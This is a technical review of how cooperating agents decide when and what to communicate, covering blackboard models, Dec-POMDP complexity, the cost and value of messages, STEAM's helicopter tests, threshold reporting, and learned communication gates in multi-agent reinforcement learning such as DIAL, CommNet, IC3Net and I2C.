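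The amount of communication also depends on when agents write. In the simple method, 100 agents write one after another, so each can see what is already on the board. If they all write at once, they can't avoid repeating one another. In *A Rounds vs. Communication Tradeoff for Multi-Party Set Disjointness* (2017), Braverman and Oshman worked out how much communication is needed when agents write simultaneously in at most R rounds. Apart from smaller factors, it is on the order of n × k^(1/R). For 100 agents, k^(1/R) is 100 with one round, 10 with two and about 4.6 with three. With one round, the blackboard therefore loses roughly all of its advantage over private messages, but a second round recovers much of it.

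In the first round of the two-round method, each depot posts each part it lacks with a probability of roughly one in ten. A part that all 100 depots lack therefore appears about ten times, and a part that ten depots lack appears about once. In the second round, each depot posts any part it lacks that is not yet on the board. Most of these parts are missing from only a few depots, so there is little repetition. No depot needs to know in advance how many others lack the same part.

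These models also rule out silence as a signal. Braverman and Oshman require every agent to write at least one bit per round because an agent's silence could otherwise convey information without adding to the bit count. The effect is clearest with a single part, where the 100 agents must write on the order of k bits even though the record need only reveal which depot, if any, was the first to lack the part, which is less than seven bits of information. Most of the posts only confirm that a depot has the part. The agents could skip these posts by agreeing that silence means "in stock", but they would then need to know when the time for objections was over and that no silent agent had crashed.

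## Communication as a decision with a cost, 1991 to 2011

Nayyar and colleagues' method shows how a team should act on the contents of a shared memory, but it takes the rule for posting as given. Other researchers let agents choose whether to post. They gave each message a cost in the same units as the team's reward, so that an agent could compare it with the message's benefit. The cost can represent the time spent on the message, the network capacity it uses or, as Goldman and Zilberstein add in *Optimizing Information Exchange in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, the risk of revealing information to competitors.

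### One reward, separate observations

The standard model of such a team is the Dec-POMDP, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2000, define it for m agents. It consists of:

- a set of states of the world, with a known starting state
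- a set of actions for each agent
- the probability P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₘ) that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ to aₘ
- a reward R(s, a₁, …, aₘ) for the team as a whole
- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations given the actions and the new state
- a horizon T, the number of steps.

At each step the agents act at the same time, the world changes, and each agent receives its own observation. An agent's policy specifies an action for every possible sequence of its observations. A designer can work out all the policies together in advance, but each agent then has to follow its policy using only its own observations. The problem is to find the combination of policies with the highest expected total reward.

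The number of possible joint policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose that at each of three steps, two agents each receive one of two possible observations and then choose one of two actions. Each agent may face 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 observation sequences, so it has 2^14 = 16,384 possible policies, and the pair has about 268 million. With a fourth step, each agent has about a billion policies and the pair has about 10^18.

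Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, so no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. They expected, but did not prove, that exact methods would take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

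Their proof also shows why the lack of communication matters. It starts from the puzzle of whether a very large floor can be tiled so that all neighbouring tiles match. In the team version, the environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position, and the team loses a point if the two tiles break the rules. Neither agent knows which position the other has seen, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed on a tiling for the whole floor. If they could tell each other their positions first, they would need only two tiles that fit together.

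### Free broadcasts and priced ones

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) adds messages to this model. At each step, an agent makes an observation, chooses a message or stays silent, reads the others' messages, which arrive instantly and without errors, and then acts. Each agent therefore has a policy for its actions and a communication policy for its messages. Sending messages lowers the team's reward.

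If messages are free, every agent should broadcast every observation. Pynadath and Tambe prove that no other communication policy can yield more reward, including policies that withhold, summarize or misreport observations. Agents with all the observations can still work out what they would have done with less information, and do that if it is best. Since they all have the same history, they can look up their actions in one common plan. Planning for the team is then the same problem as planning for one agent that receives all the observations and controls all the actions.

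The table gives Pynadath and Tambe's results for the difficulty of finding the best policies.

| What the agents can observe | No messages, or messages at a price | Free broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| The agents see the whole state only between them | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even together, they see only part of the state | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

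Problems in P can be solved in polynomial time. Those in PSPACE can be solved with polynomial memory but may need exponential time. Even the easiest entries can be impractical, because the time depends on the number of states, which may be very large.

Adding a cost to messages makes the problem hard again, because a method that can plan for every cost must also handle costs so high that no message is worth sending, which amounts to solving every problem without communication. At moderate costs, each agent must also decide from its private observations whether to send a message, and the agents' histories differ again whenever one of them stays silent. What a reader should conclude from silence depends on the sender's rule, and the best rule depends on how the reader will act, so the designer has to choose the sender's rule and the reader's response together.

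Some teams are easier to plan for. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011; first published in 2004) describes two robots that have to meet on a grid. Each knows its own position but not the other's, and a robot that tries to move sometimes stays where it is. When the robots communicate, both send information, and each exchange carries a fixed penalty. Goldman and Zilberstein show that under these conditions the robots need to send only their latest positions. Promises, instructions or summaries could not improve the result, because the two positions describe the whole state.

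After an exchange, the robots can forget everything that happened before it, and each can choose its next action from the last shared state, its own position and the time. If neither robot affects the other's movements or observations, this makes the planning problem NP-complete, which is still hard but much easier than the general case. The result depends on each message carrying the same penalty, whatever its length. If longer messages carry a larger penalty, a robot may do better to send one coordinate, or its distance from a landmark.

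### The value of a message

The value of communication is the team's expected reward if an agent sends a message minus its expected reward if the agent stays silent, before subtracting the price:

VoC = Σ P(s | h) × [V_send(s) − V_silent(s)]

Here h is everything the agent knows, and the sum covers every situation s that the agent considers possible, including what its teammates may have observed. V_send(s) and V_silent(s) are the expected future rewards in s with and without the message. The agent should send the message if the message's value is greater than its cost, c.

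Suppose two robots earn 10 if they both go to the site that is open, and nothing otherwise. Site A is open with probability 0.7, and otherwise site B is open. Only robot 1 can see which site is open. If it never sends a message, the best plan is for both robots to always go to A.

| Robot 1's rule | Expected reward | If c = 1 | If c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speak | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Always speak | 10 − c | 9 | 6 |
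| Speak only when B is open | 10 − 0.3c | 9.7 | 8.8 |

A message has no value when A is open, because robot 2 would go to A anyway, but it raises the reward from 0 to 10 when B is open. Sending a message only when B is open is therefore worthwhile if each message reduces the reward by less than 10, whereas always sending one is better than never sending one only if the reduction is less than 3.

Under the third rule, silence carries information. Robot 2 starts with a probability of 0.7 that A is open. If the time for a message passes and none arrives, it can be certain that A is open, and nothing is deducted from the reward. For this to work, robot 2 has to know the rule and know that robot 1 has had its chance to speak. Silence should also stand for the more common case, because if robot 1 spoke only when A was open, the expected reward would fall to 10 − 0.7c.

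Now suppose that each message has a probability p of getting lost. When robot 2 hears nothing, either A is open or B is open and the message is missing. The probability that A is open is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3p),

which is about 96% if p is 0.1. Robot 2 should still go to A, but it will sometimes be wrong, and the expected reward falls to 10 − 3p − 0.3c. The value of the message falls from 10 to 10(1 − p), or 9 in this case.

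If Robot 1 sends the message twice, the second copy helps only if the first is lost and the second arrives, so its value is 10p(1 − p), or 0.9. A third copy would add 0.09. The robots should stop sending copies once another would cost more than it adds, whereas the two generals could never stop because they required certainty.

If robot 1 always sent a message, robot 2 would know when one had been lost and could ask for it again. If there were no time to resend it, robot 2 would still have to guess, and the team would earn only 10 − 3p − c.

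### Predicting what the listener will do

An agent can calculate the value of a message only if it can predict how the message will change other agents' actions. In *The Utility of Communication in Coordinating Intelligent Agents*, Gmytrasiewicz, Durfee and Wehe (1991) had agents build models of one another to make these predictions. A model could include what the other agent believed about the first agent, and so on. The method also allowed for unreliable channels and could calculate whether an acknowledgement was worth sending.

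*The Utility of Embedded Communications*, by Durfee, Gmytrasiewicz and Rosenschein, gives an example in which two robots gather information from hilltops. The view is worth 2 from the low hill and 4 from the high hill. Each robot benefits from whatever either one sees but bears only its own travel cost. For Robot 1, that cost is 1 to reach the low hill and 2 to reach the high one.

Robot 2 is closer to the high hill, but trees probably block its view. Robot 1 estimates only a 10% chance that robot 2 can see the hill, and predicts that otherwise robot 2 will stay where it is. Without a message, robot 1's best choice is to go to the high hill itself, for a gain of 4 − 2 = 2. If it tells robot 2 about the hill, robot 2 will go there and robot 1 can go to the low one, for a gain of 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, so the message is worth 3.

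If there is only one tree, robot 1 may be 99% sure that robot 2 can already see the high hill. Telling robot 2 about the hill would then raise robot 1's expected gain by only 0.04, from 4.96 to 5, so a message that subtracts 0.1 is not worth sending. But if robot 2 asks whether there is a viewpoint on the other side of the tree, robot 1 learns that robot 2 cannot see the hill, and the value of telling it rises to 3. Questions are useful because the agent that lacks a piece of information may be the only one that knows it is missing.

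These robots maximise their own gains, not a shared reward, so robot 1 answers only because it benefits from answering. In *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001) point out that such agents may ignore questions whose answers would help only the agent that asked. They also call their calculation myopic because it counts only the immediate effects of a message.

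### STEAM and the two helicopters

Milind Tambe's STEAM, a 1997 system for teams of agents, uses three numbers instead of a detailed model of the listener. When an agent sees that the team has achieved a joint goal, it considers the probability τ that some teammates have not noticed, the cost C_mt if they carry on regardless, and the cost C_c of telling them. It sends a message if

τ × C_mt > C_c.

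For example, if τ is 0.3 and C_mt is 5, the agent will send a message that costs 1 but not one that costs 2.

Pynadath and Tambe tested this rule in a simulation with two helicopters crossing enemy territory. A heavily armed escort flies ahead and destroys a radar station somewhere on the route. The transport helicopter has too little firepower to destroy the radar, so it has to fly low, at half speed, until it knows the radar is gone. It may see the destruction itself, or the escort can tell it. The team earns a reward for each step a helicopter spends at the destination, so arriving earlier earns more.

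The researchers varied the penalty for sending the message and the chance that the transport would notice the radar's destruction, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each combination, they measured how much less expected reward a rule earned than a more careful calculation. When the escort destroyed the radar, that calculation considered every possible future with and without the message.

| Escort's rule | Average loss | Largest loss |
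|---|---|---|
| Always tell the transport | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never tell it | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low setting for C_mt | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium setting for C_mt | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always sending the message and never sending it did about equally badly on average, but in opposite conditions. STEAM did much better because it could switch between them, but for any given communication cost and visibility it either always sent the message or never did. The careful calculation also considered the transport's position, since even a high-cost message could be worthwhile if the transport still had a long way to go.

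STEAM tended to send too many messages when the penalty for sending them was high and the transport was unlikely to notice the radar's destruction. Tambe had seen this in an earlier, more realistic helicopter simulation and treated it as an exception, but it occurred across a wide range of conditions in the new tests. In many of the test cases, the best policy sometimes left the transport unaware that the radar was gone, because the penalty for making the news common knowledge would have exceeded the benefit to the team.

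Even the careful calculation was not quite optimal, because it covered only messages sent at the moment the escort destroyed the radar. When the transport had a good chance of noticing for itself, the best policy was for the escort to wait one step and watch how far the transport moved. If the transport was still flying slowly, it had not noticed, and the escort told it. This policy raised the expected reward by only 0.011 on average, but by up to 0.120.

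The careful calculation took less than five seconds in this small problem, but in general its running time grows exponentially with the number of steps. STEAM's rule takes the same short time however long the task is, so its errors may be acceptable in larger problems.

### Exchanging everything occasionally

In 2001 Ping Xuan, Lesser and Shlomo Zilberstein studied a form of communication in which all agents share their states whenever one of them decides to communicate. Every agent then has the same complete information about the team, but this information becomes less accurate until the next exchange.

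In *Multi-Agent Policies*, Xuan and Lesser (2001) started with a centralised plan, in which each agent's action depends on the state of the whole team, and turned it into a separate policy for each agent, with rules for obtaining the information it lacks. Following the centralised plan exactly would require every agent to report its state at every step. Lesser and Corkill recount that many of these reports were unnecessary, and that at least in examples with two agents, the team could omit them and still act optimally. An agent does not need to know which of two states its teammate is in if its own best action is the same in both.

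The researchers then let agents estimate their teammates' likely states from the policies the teammates were following. This removed much of the remaining communication and reduced reward only slightly.

Maayan Roth, Reid Simmons and Manuela Veloso proposed a related rule in 2005 for teams whose combined observations do not reveal the whole state. According to *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication* (Becker, Carlin and colleagues, 2009), an agent following this rule communicates when it determines that its information would change a teammate's action. The rule accounts for what the team as a whole may believe about the world, but not for the possibility that the teammate is about to communicate.

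In 2011 Feng Wu, Zilberstein and Xiaoping Chen proposed a method in which agents plan during the task using only information they all have, so they arrive at the same plan without exchanging messages. Each agent also compares its private observations with the team's shared beliefs and starts an exchange when the two are inconsistent. It can postpone the exchange if the channel is unavailable. In most tests, the team earned much more reward than with the best earlier method of planning during a task, and communicated much less.

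An agent can check whether an observation contradicts the common picture more easily than it can calculate the value of sending it, but the two methods may lead to different decisions. An observation can contradict the picture without affecting what anyone should do, and a teammate may need one that fits the picture to choose between two actions.

### Errors from looking only one step ahead

To calculate the exact value of a message, an agent would have to consider every later opportunity to communicate, for itself and for its teammates. Most practical rules assume there will be no such opportunities. Becker and colleagues examined the errors that result from this assumption.

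One error is to assume that teammates never start an exchange. In the paper's example, agent 1 is equally likely to find sample A or sample B. Agent 2's current plan suits A, and the team earns 12 if the plan fits the sample and 2 if it does not. If agent 1 finds B, it calculates that an exchange is worth 10. Agent 2 does not know which sample agent 1 found, so it calculates an average value of 5.

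At a price just below 5, agent 2 starts an exchange every time, and the team earns slightly more than 12 − 5 = 7. Half of these exchanges are useless because agent 1 has found A. At a price just above 5, agent 2 stops starting exchanges. Agent 1 still speaks when it finds B, so the team pays only half the time and earns about 12 − 2.5 = 9.5. The higher price improves the result because it makes agent 2 rely on agent 1 to speak when necessary, as it should have done at the lower price.

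Two agents can also count the same benefit twice. In another example, one agent calculates a net gain of 2 from speaking in a certain state, and the other calculates a net gain of 1. If both follow their calculations, the team should expect to lose 1, because both figures include the same favourable situation. If only the first agent speaks, the team gains 2. Becker and colleagues correct both kinds of error by choosing the agents' communication rules together. Finding the best combination can take exponential time, but a simpler search quickly finds a pair of rules that neither agent can improve by changing its own.

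Agents can also err by communicating as soon as a message's value exceeds its cost, even when waiting would be better. To avoid this, Becker and colleagues have each agent compare communicating now with deciding again at the next step. In one example, each of two agents might have useful information, one of them a step later than the other. Waiting for the second step halved the expected amount of communication without reducing the reward before communication costs. Waiting helps here by letting agents combine or avoid messages, whereas the delays Lesser and Corkill described helped by keeping agents from repeatedly disrupting one another's work.

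The two corrections deal with separate problems, so the researchers combined them and let agents look several steps ahead. They tested the result on two tasks:

- Two rovers on Mars choose which sites to examine with limited battery power, and some findings are valuable only if both rovers collect them. With the original rule, the reward varied erratically as the price rose. With the combined method, it was higher and declined smoothly.
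- Two satellites scan four locations, and the time each scan takes is uncertain. They earn a large bonus if they both scan the second location at the fifth step. Under the original rule, the first satellite communicated too often after completing its first scan. The combined method did better except when communication was free or so expensive that it was never useful.

In the rover test, planning with the original rule took about 11 seconds. Choosing the rules together took 50% longer, and looking further ahead took longer still.

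The combined method still has a weakness because the agents choose their physical actions as if they will never communicate again. They may therefore avoid a plan that would be best if they could exchange a message halfway through, such as splitting up to search two areas and then meeting wherever one of them finds something. Improving the timing of messages cannot recover the lost reward, because the agents never start the plan.

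### Timetables and thresholds

Designers can avoid most of these calculations by tying messages to a simple event. In *Cooperative Information Sharing to Improve Distributed Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2011, first published in 2005), Dutta, Jennings and Moreau have agents share information only after they complete a task, and only with the agents that worked on it. They tested this in a simulated wireless telephone network, where each agent controls the capacity of one node and helps find routes for calls. After handling a call, the agents involved tell each other how much capacity they have, which improves their estimates for later calls.

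This raised the proportion of calls connected by up to 60% compared with established routing methods, and in some settings it used only a quarter as many messages. Dutta and colleagues also tried having every agent broadcast every change in its state. That simulation ran out of memory even with the smallest network and the lightest traffic, though it ran on a single computer with 2 gigabytes.

An agent that keeps others informed about a constantly changing quantity can report at fixed intervals or whenever the quantity has changed by a certain amount. The control engineers Karl Johan Åström and Bo Bernhardsson compared these methods in 1999. Suppose a truck's lateness follows a random walk, so that it is equally likely to rise or fall at each moment, and its variance grows by 1 per unit of time. The dispatcher relies on the last report. Let x be the difference between the actual and reported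 lateness, so x returns to 0 after each report.

With reports at regular intervals of h, the mean squared error equals the time since the last report, so it rises steadily from 0 to h and averages h/2.

With a threshold, the truck reports when x reaches either d or −d. To find the average error, treat the random walk as a series of very small steps of size e, each taking time e²:

1. A step changes x² to either (x + e)² or (x − e)², which average x² + e². So x² rises by an average of 1 per unit of time. It has to reach d² before the truck reports, so the average time between reports is d². For an average of one report per time h, d² must equal h.
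2. In the same way, x⁴ becomes an average of x⁴ + 6x²e² + e⁴. The last term is negligible for small steps, so x⁴ rises at an average rate of 6x² per unit of time.
3. At the next report, x⁴ equals d⁴. The squared error added up over the whole interval therefore averages d⁴/6. Dividing this by the average length of the interval, d², gives a mean squared error of d²/6, or h/6.

With the same average number of reports, the threshold reduces the mean squared error to a third of the timetable's, or it gives the same accuracy with a third as many reports. The timetable wastes some reports when little has changed, and sometimes leaves a large error uncorrected until the next report is due.

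For example, suppose time and lateness are both in minutes and the truck sends one report every 12 minutes on average. The root-mean-square error is about 2.4 minutes with a timetable and 1.4 minutes with a threshold of √12, or about 3.5, minutes.

The best threshold depends on the price of a report. If the cost of inaccuracy per minute equals the mean squared error, the total cost per minute is h/6 + c/h with a threshold and h/2 + c/h with a timetable. The lowest total with a threshold comes at h = √(6c). At a price of 24, this gives the same 12-minute average interval and a total cost of 4 per minute. The best timetable has a report about every 7 minutes and costs about 6.9 per minute. (In later systems, agents learn when to send through gates instead of using a threshold that a designer has calculated.)

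The factor of three applies to this particular random walk. With a threshold, the truck also has to monitor its lateness continuously, whereas on a timetable it could check only when a report was due. The threshold also requires the dispatcher to take silence as a sign that the truck's lateness is still within 3.5 minutes of the last reported figure. If a report goes missing, the dispatcher continues to believe this when it is no longer true. With a timetable, the dispatcher would notice the missing report as soon as it was due. A truck on an unreliable channel could use a threshold for most reports and add an occasional one at a fixed time to show that the channel still works.

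## Agents that learn when to communicate, 2016 to 2026

A designer can calculate the best moment to send a message only when the problem is small or has a simple form, like the truck whose lateness follows a random walk. In 2016 several groups began to train neural networks to find a rule for when to send messages. With reinforcement learning, the agents attempt a task many times in a simulator, and a learning program adjusts their networks over these attempts, called episodes, so nobody has to work out the value of a message in advance.

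### Training together, acting apart

An agent that learns independently treats its teammates as part of the environment. Those teammates are also learning, so the environment keeps changing in ways the agent cannot account for. Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad (2019), in *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the biggest challenge for independent learners.

Most of the methods in this field therefore use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning program can use every agent's observations, actions and messages. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations and what it receives through the channel. The delivery agents, for example, could practise on simulated days in which the learning program has data on every road and truck. In many versions, a component called the critic uses information about the whole situation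 to estimate future reward, and these estimates guide the agents' learning. The agents don't need the critic after training.

### Learned messages

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested two ways for agents to learn which messages to send. In one, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), sending a message is another action the agent can choose. The agent's network estimates the future reward for each possible message, and the agent usually sends the one with the highest estimate.

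Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) makes more use of centralised training. A neural network learns by calculating how a small change in each of its internal numbers would affect its error. DIAL connects the sender's network to the receiver's during training, so this calculation continues back through the message into the sender. The sender learns how to change its message to reduce the receiver's error. After training, the agents round each message to 0 or 1.

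One test was a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day the warden takes one of them, chosen at random, to a room with a light bulb. The prisoner can switch the bulb on or off, so it is in effect a blackboard that holds one bit. The prisoner can also announce that everyone has visited the room. The team earns 1 point if this is true and loses 1 if it is false.

With three prisoners, both RIAL and DIAL found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes. In the strategy DIAL learned, the bulb shows from the third day whether one or two prisoners have visited. With four prisoners, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents without messages. Giving all the agents copies of one network helped, since they did not have to discover the same code independently. *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016) reports an earlier version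 of the experiment that includes a control with the switch disabled. The agents with a working switch did clearly better only after about 3,500 episodes.

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) introduced CommNet in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*. CommNet has no rule for when to send. Every agent broadcasts a list of numbers at every step and receives the average of the others' lists. The researchers tested CommNet on a simulated traffic junction with up to ten cars. At each step, a car either moves forward or brakes, and it sees only the cells next to its own. With CommNet, 1.6% of episodes included a collision, compared with 9.4% for the same kind of network without communication.

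The agents could not switch their messages off, but most messages were close to zero. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that the averaging may be the reason, because no agent can be understood if they all communicate at once. With ten cars, each car receives the average of nine messages, so the other eight can drown out any one of them.

### A gate and a price

IC3Net, from Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, adds a gate to CommNet. At each step, a small network reads agent k's internal state and sets its gate gₖ to 1 (send) or 0 (stay silent). If hₖ is agent k's message and there are J agents, agent j receives a transformed version of

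Σ gₖhₖ / (J − 1), summed over all agents k other than j.

IC3Net's gate is either on or off, so it can't be trained with DIAL's method, which relies on calculating the effect of small changes. IC3Net instead uses REINFORCE, which tries both settings and makes the choices that preceded high rewards more likely. Each agent also learns from its own reward instead of the team's average.

Singh and colleagues examined the gates in a game where predators search a grid for a stationary prey. The prey, which earned a reward for every step until a predator reached it, learned not to send messages. Predators that competed for the reward communicated while searching and stopped once they reached the prey. When the predators gained from one another's success, they kept their gates open almost all the time.

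This last result fits Pynadath and Tambe's theorem about free broadcasts, since IC3Net does not charge for messages. To make a cooperative team send fewer messages, the designer has to add a price. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, define the objective as the expected total of reward minus communication cost. If every message has the same price λ, it is

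J = E[ Σₜ ( rₜ − λ Σₖ gₖ,ₜ ) ],

where rₜ is the team's reward at step t and the inner sum counts the messages sent at that step.

Suppose that in a given situation an agent sends a message with probability p, and the message raises the team's later reward by V on average. With a penalty of λ per message, the gate adds p(V − λ) to the objective. Training should push p towards 1 if V is greater than λ and towards 0 if it is smaller, so the agents end up sending messages only in situations where V exceeds λ. If V is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, the share of these situations is 1 − λ/10, which is 80% when λ is 2 and 30% when λ is 7. A designer who can allow messages in only 20% of situations would set λ to 8.

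In practice, the distribution of V is unknown beforehand and changes as the agents learn. The designer can instead adjust λ during training, raising it whenever the agents send more than the channel allows.

IC3Net's best-looking results do not show whether learning when to communicate helps. On the medium traffic junction, where cars could not see one another, it completed 89.3% of episodes without a collision, compared with 54.3% for CommNet. But Singh and colleagues held the gate open in the traffic tests because they expected the cars to need communication almost all the time, and they attribute the improvement to the individual rewards. The gate was active in the predator game on a 20 × 20 grid, where IC3Net needed 52.4 steps on average and CommNet 76.5, but the two systems differed in their rewards as well as in the gate.

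### Competing for the channel

With a gate, each agent decides separately, so several may send at once. *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2018), by Jiechuan Jiang and Zongqing Lu, presents ATOC, which forms groups instead. The groups are meant for large teams, where agents cannot pick out the useful part of what everyone shares. An attention unit in each agent determines whether the agent needs to communicate. As *F2A2* (2020) describes the method, an agent whose unit outputs 1 founds a group, and others join an existing group by a fixed rule. A shared network then combines the members' information into messages. Jiang and Lu report better results than existing methods in several environments.

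*Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Moon et al., 2019) introduces SchedNet, which assumes a radio channel that only k agents can use at each step. Each agent's network calculates a priority from its own observation, and the k agents with the highest priorities broadcast. A protocol like the one in Wi-Fi can compare the priorities without a central scheduler. SchedNet's agents learn how to set these priorities, whereas Hearsay-II's scheduler ranked competing contributions using a method written by its programmers.

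Kim and colleagues tested SchedNet with four predators chasing a moving prey. One predator could see a 5 × 5 area and the others 3 × 3, and only one could broadcast at each step. Learned priorities improved the capture time by 43% compared with taking turns. Both versions sent the same number of messages, so the improvement came from the choice of speaker. In one stretch of 25 steps, the predator with the wider view broadcast 14 times and the others 3, 4 and 4 times. Agents that took turns did about as well as agents trained with a different method and no communication.

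### Sending when it would change a choice

Other rules depend on how much a message is likely to matter. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes event-triggered communication, in which an agent monitors something such as its own state or a change in its policy, and sends a message when a set condition is met. The truck's lateness threshold is a simple example. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020) describes variance-based control, a method from 2019. The agents estimate how good each action is, and an agent uses the variance of these estimates to decide whether to broadcast. The other agents then decide whether to reply.

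Ding and colleagues' own method, I2C, starts from the receiver. An agent asks a teammate for information if the teammate is likely to affect its choice. The agents learn whom to ask in three steps:

1. The critic estimates the value of every combination of actions. For agents A and B, the program turns these values into the probabilities with which A should choose each action, first taking B's action into account and then ignoring it.
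2. The program measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if they are the same. It labels the situation "ask" if the result reaches a threshold.
3. A small network learns to predict this label from A's own observation, because A will not have the critic after training.

Suppose truck A would choose between two loading bays with equal probability if it ignored truck B. If taking B's choice into account changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If it changes them only to 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is about 0.005. With a threshold of 0.1, A should ask only in the first case. The threshold controls the number of messages, as the penalty per message does for a gate. Ding and colleagues chose it by testing values that would label as "ask", for example,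 10%, 20% or 30% of the training situations.

In one task, seven agents tried to cover seven landmarks without colliding.

| Whom an agent asks | Landmarks covered | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates that I2C selects | 6.13 | −0.73 |
| Every teammate it can see | 4.69 | −1.08 |
| Random teammates, about as often as I2C | 4.79 | −1.30 |
| Nobody | 4.25 | −1.26 |

The comparison with random requests is the most useful, because the number of messages is nearly the same and only their selection differs. I2C agents contacted more than 80% of the teammates they could see near the start of an episode, when they were choosing landmarks, and about 10% near the end. Ding and colleagues also conclude that useless messages do harm, since agents that made random requests earned less reward than agents that made none. The evidence is weak, because the difference in reward is 0.04, much smaller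 than the variation between test runs, and the agents that asked at random covered more landmarks.

### Why timing is hard to learn

The drawback of sending a message is immediate, but the benefit comes later, through another agent's behaviour. The learning algorithm therefore has to identify which message deserves the credit. An episode with ten cars and 40 steps can include 400 decisions to send or stay silent, all of which affect the same total reward. Individual rewards make each agent's own actions easier to judge, but they leave out most of a message's value because the sender is not rewarded for how its information helps others.

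A second difficulty is that, early in training, a useful message brings no reward until the receiver has learned to act on it. Foerster and colleagues point out that the sender will meanwhile learn to stop sending it. They demonstrate this with two agents that each see a random bit. Agent 1 sends a message, and agent 2 then chooses between two actions. The right action depends on both bits and scores 1 point, while the wrong one loses 1. Until agent 2 uses the message, it is right half the time, so every message has an average reward of zero and RIAL's sender has nothing to learn from. DIAL's sender can still learn because the correction it gets from agent 2 also depends on agent 2's bit and action, so the corrections do not cancel out.

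Adding a penalty for each message makes this worse. While no agent uses the messages, V is zero and sending one only incurs the penalty λ, so the gate learns to close. It may then take a long time to reopen. In a standard gate, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is an adjustable number, and training changes θ in proportion to p(1 − p)(V − λ). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is one half but about 0.01 when p is 1%, so the same V − λ changes θ about 25 times more slowly once the gate has nearly closed. One precaution is to train without the penalty until the agents have learned to use the messages.

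Researchers have also added training goals besides reward to help agents develop a code. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds goals for "positive signalling", in which messages depend on what the sender sees, and "positive listening", in which they affect what the receiver does. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) reports that in a game based on recognising images, agents trained by reward stayed close to random guessing with or without these goals, as did agents that could not communicate. Agents did better with the paper's own method, which trains each agent to compress its observation into a message from which a network can reconstruct the observation. The messages therefore carry information before any agent has learned to use them.

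Learning programs often store old episodes and reuse them, but Foerster and colleagues had to turn this off because all the agents kept changing as they learned. An old episode showed how teammates used to respond to a message, which could be misleading once those teammates had learned to respond differently.

Agents also have to learn to interpret silence, and some designs make it hard to recognise. In IC3Net, a silent agent adds zero to the sum of the messages. The receiver gets only this sum, so it cannot tell which agents were silent. If one agent sends 1 and another sends −1, the sum is the same as if neither had sent anything.

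### When the problem is tractable

Liu and colleagues studied which of these problems an algorithm can solve in a reasonable time. In their model, agents share some information by a fixed rule and can choose to share more, which incurs a penalty. Anything an agent shares goes to all the others, as on a blackboard.

The best case is a quasi-classical team, in which an agent that can be affected by another's action, directly or through a third agent, knows everything the other knew when it acted. A blackboard can provide this, for instance if the agents post everything they have seen after a short delay, before it can influence anyone else. They then need to decide only what is worth sending earlier. Without this property, the problem is PSPACE-hard, even if the agents' combined observations are informative. If communication is heavily penalized, the agents have little more than the information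 they already shared, so the original difficulty remains.

Even a quasi-classical problem is NP-hard if an agent's decision to send can depend on its private information, because the decision then becomes a signal. Liu and colleagues therefore require agents to base their decisions about what to send only on information they all share. Under this and some further conditions, they can find nearly optimal plans for several types of problem in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

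This condition rules out some good policies. In the earlier example of two robots and two sites, robot 1's best policy was to speak only when the less likely site was open, which only it could see. If it has to decide from shared information alone, it must always report or never report, and the team earns less. IC3Net's gate takes private information as input, so it can learn the better kind of policy, but it isn't guaranteed to.

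### Newer gates

Recent methods try to avoid training the gate by trial and error. *Early to Share, Late to Save* (2026) is about robots that follow written directions through a building and can transmit only occasionally. The agents first perform the task without communicating. The researchers then look for steps at which one agent failed and its partner succeeded, and train the gate to recognise them. This gives the gate a label to learn from at each step. However, the labels come from agents that never communicated, and agents that do communicate may fail at different steps.

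*When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026) replaces IC3Net's gate with a fixed rule. Each agent's network produces a belief, a set of probabilities for eight abstract categories, and two agents communicate when the KL divergence between their previous beliefs passes a threshold. On a 20 × 20 predator grid, the best threshold gave a success rate of 42%, compared with 31% for IC3Net. The average episode was 1.5 steps shorter, which is less than the variation between training runs. On a 10 × 10 grid, IC3Net did better than the fixed rule at every threshold.

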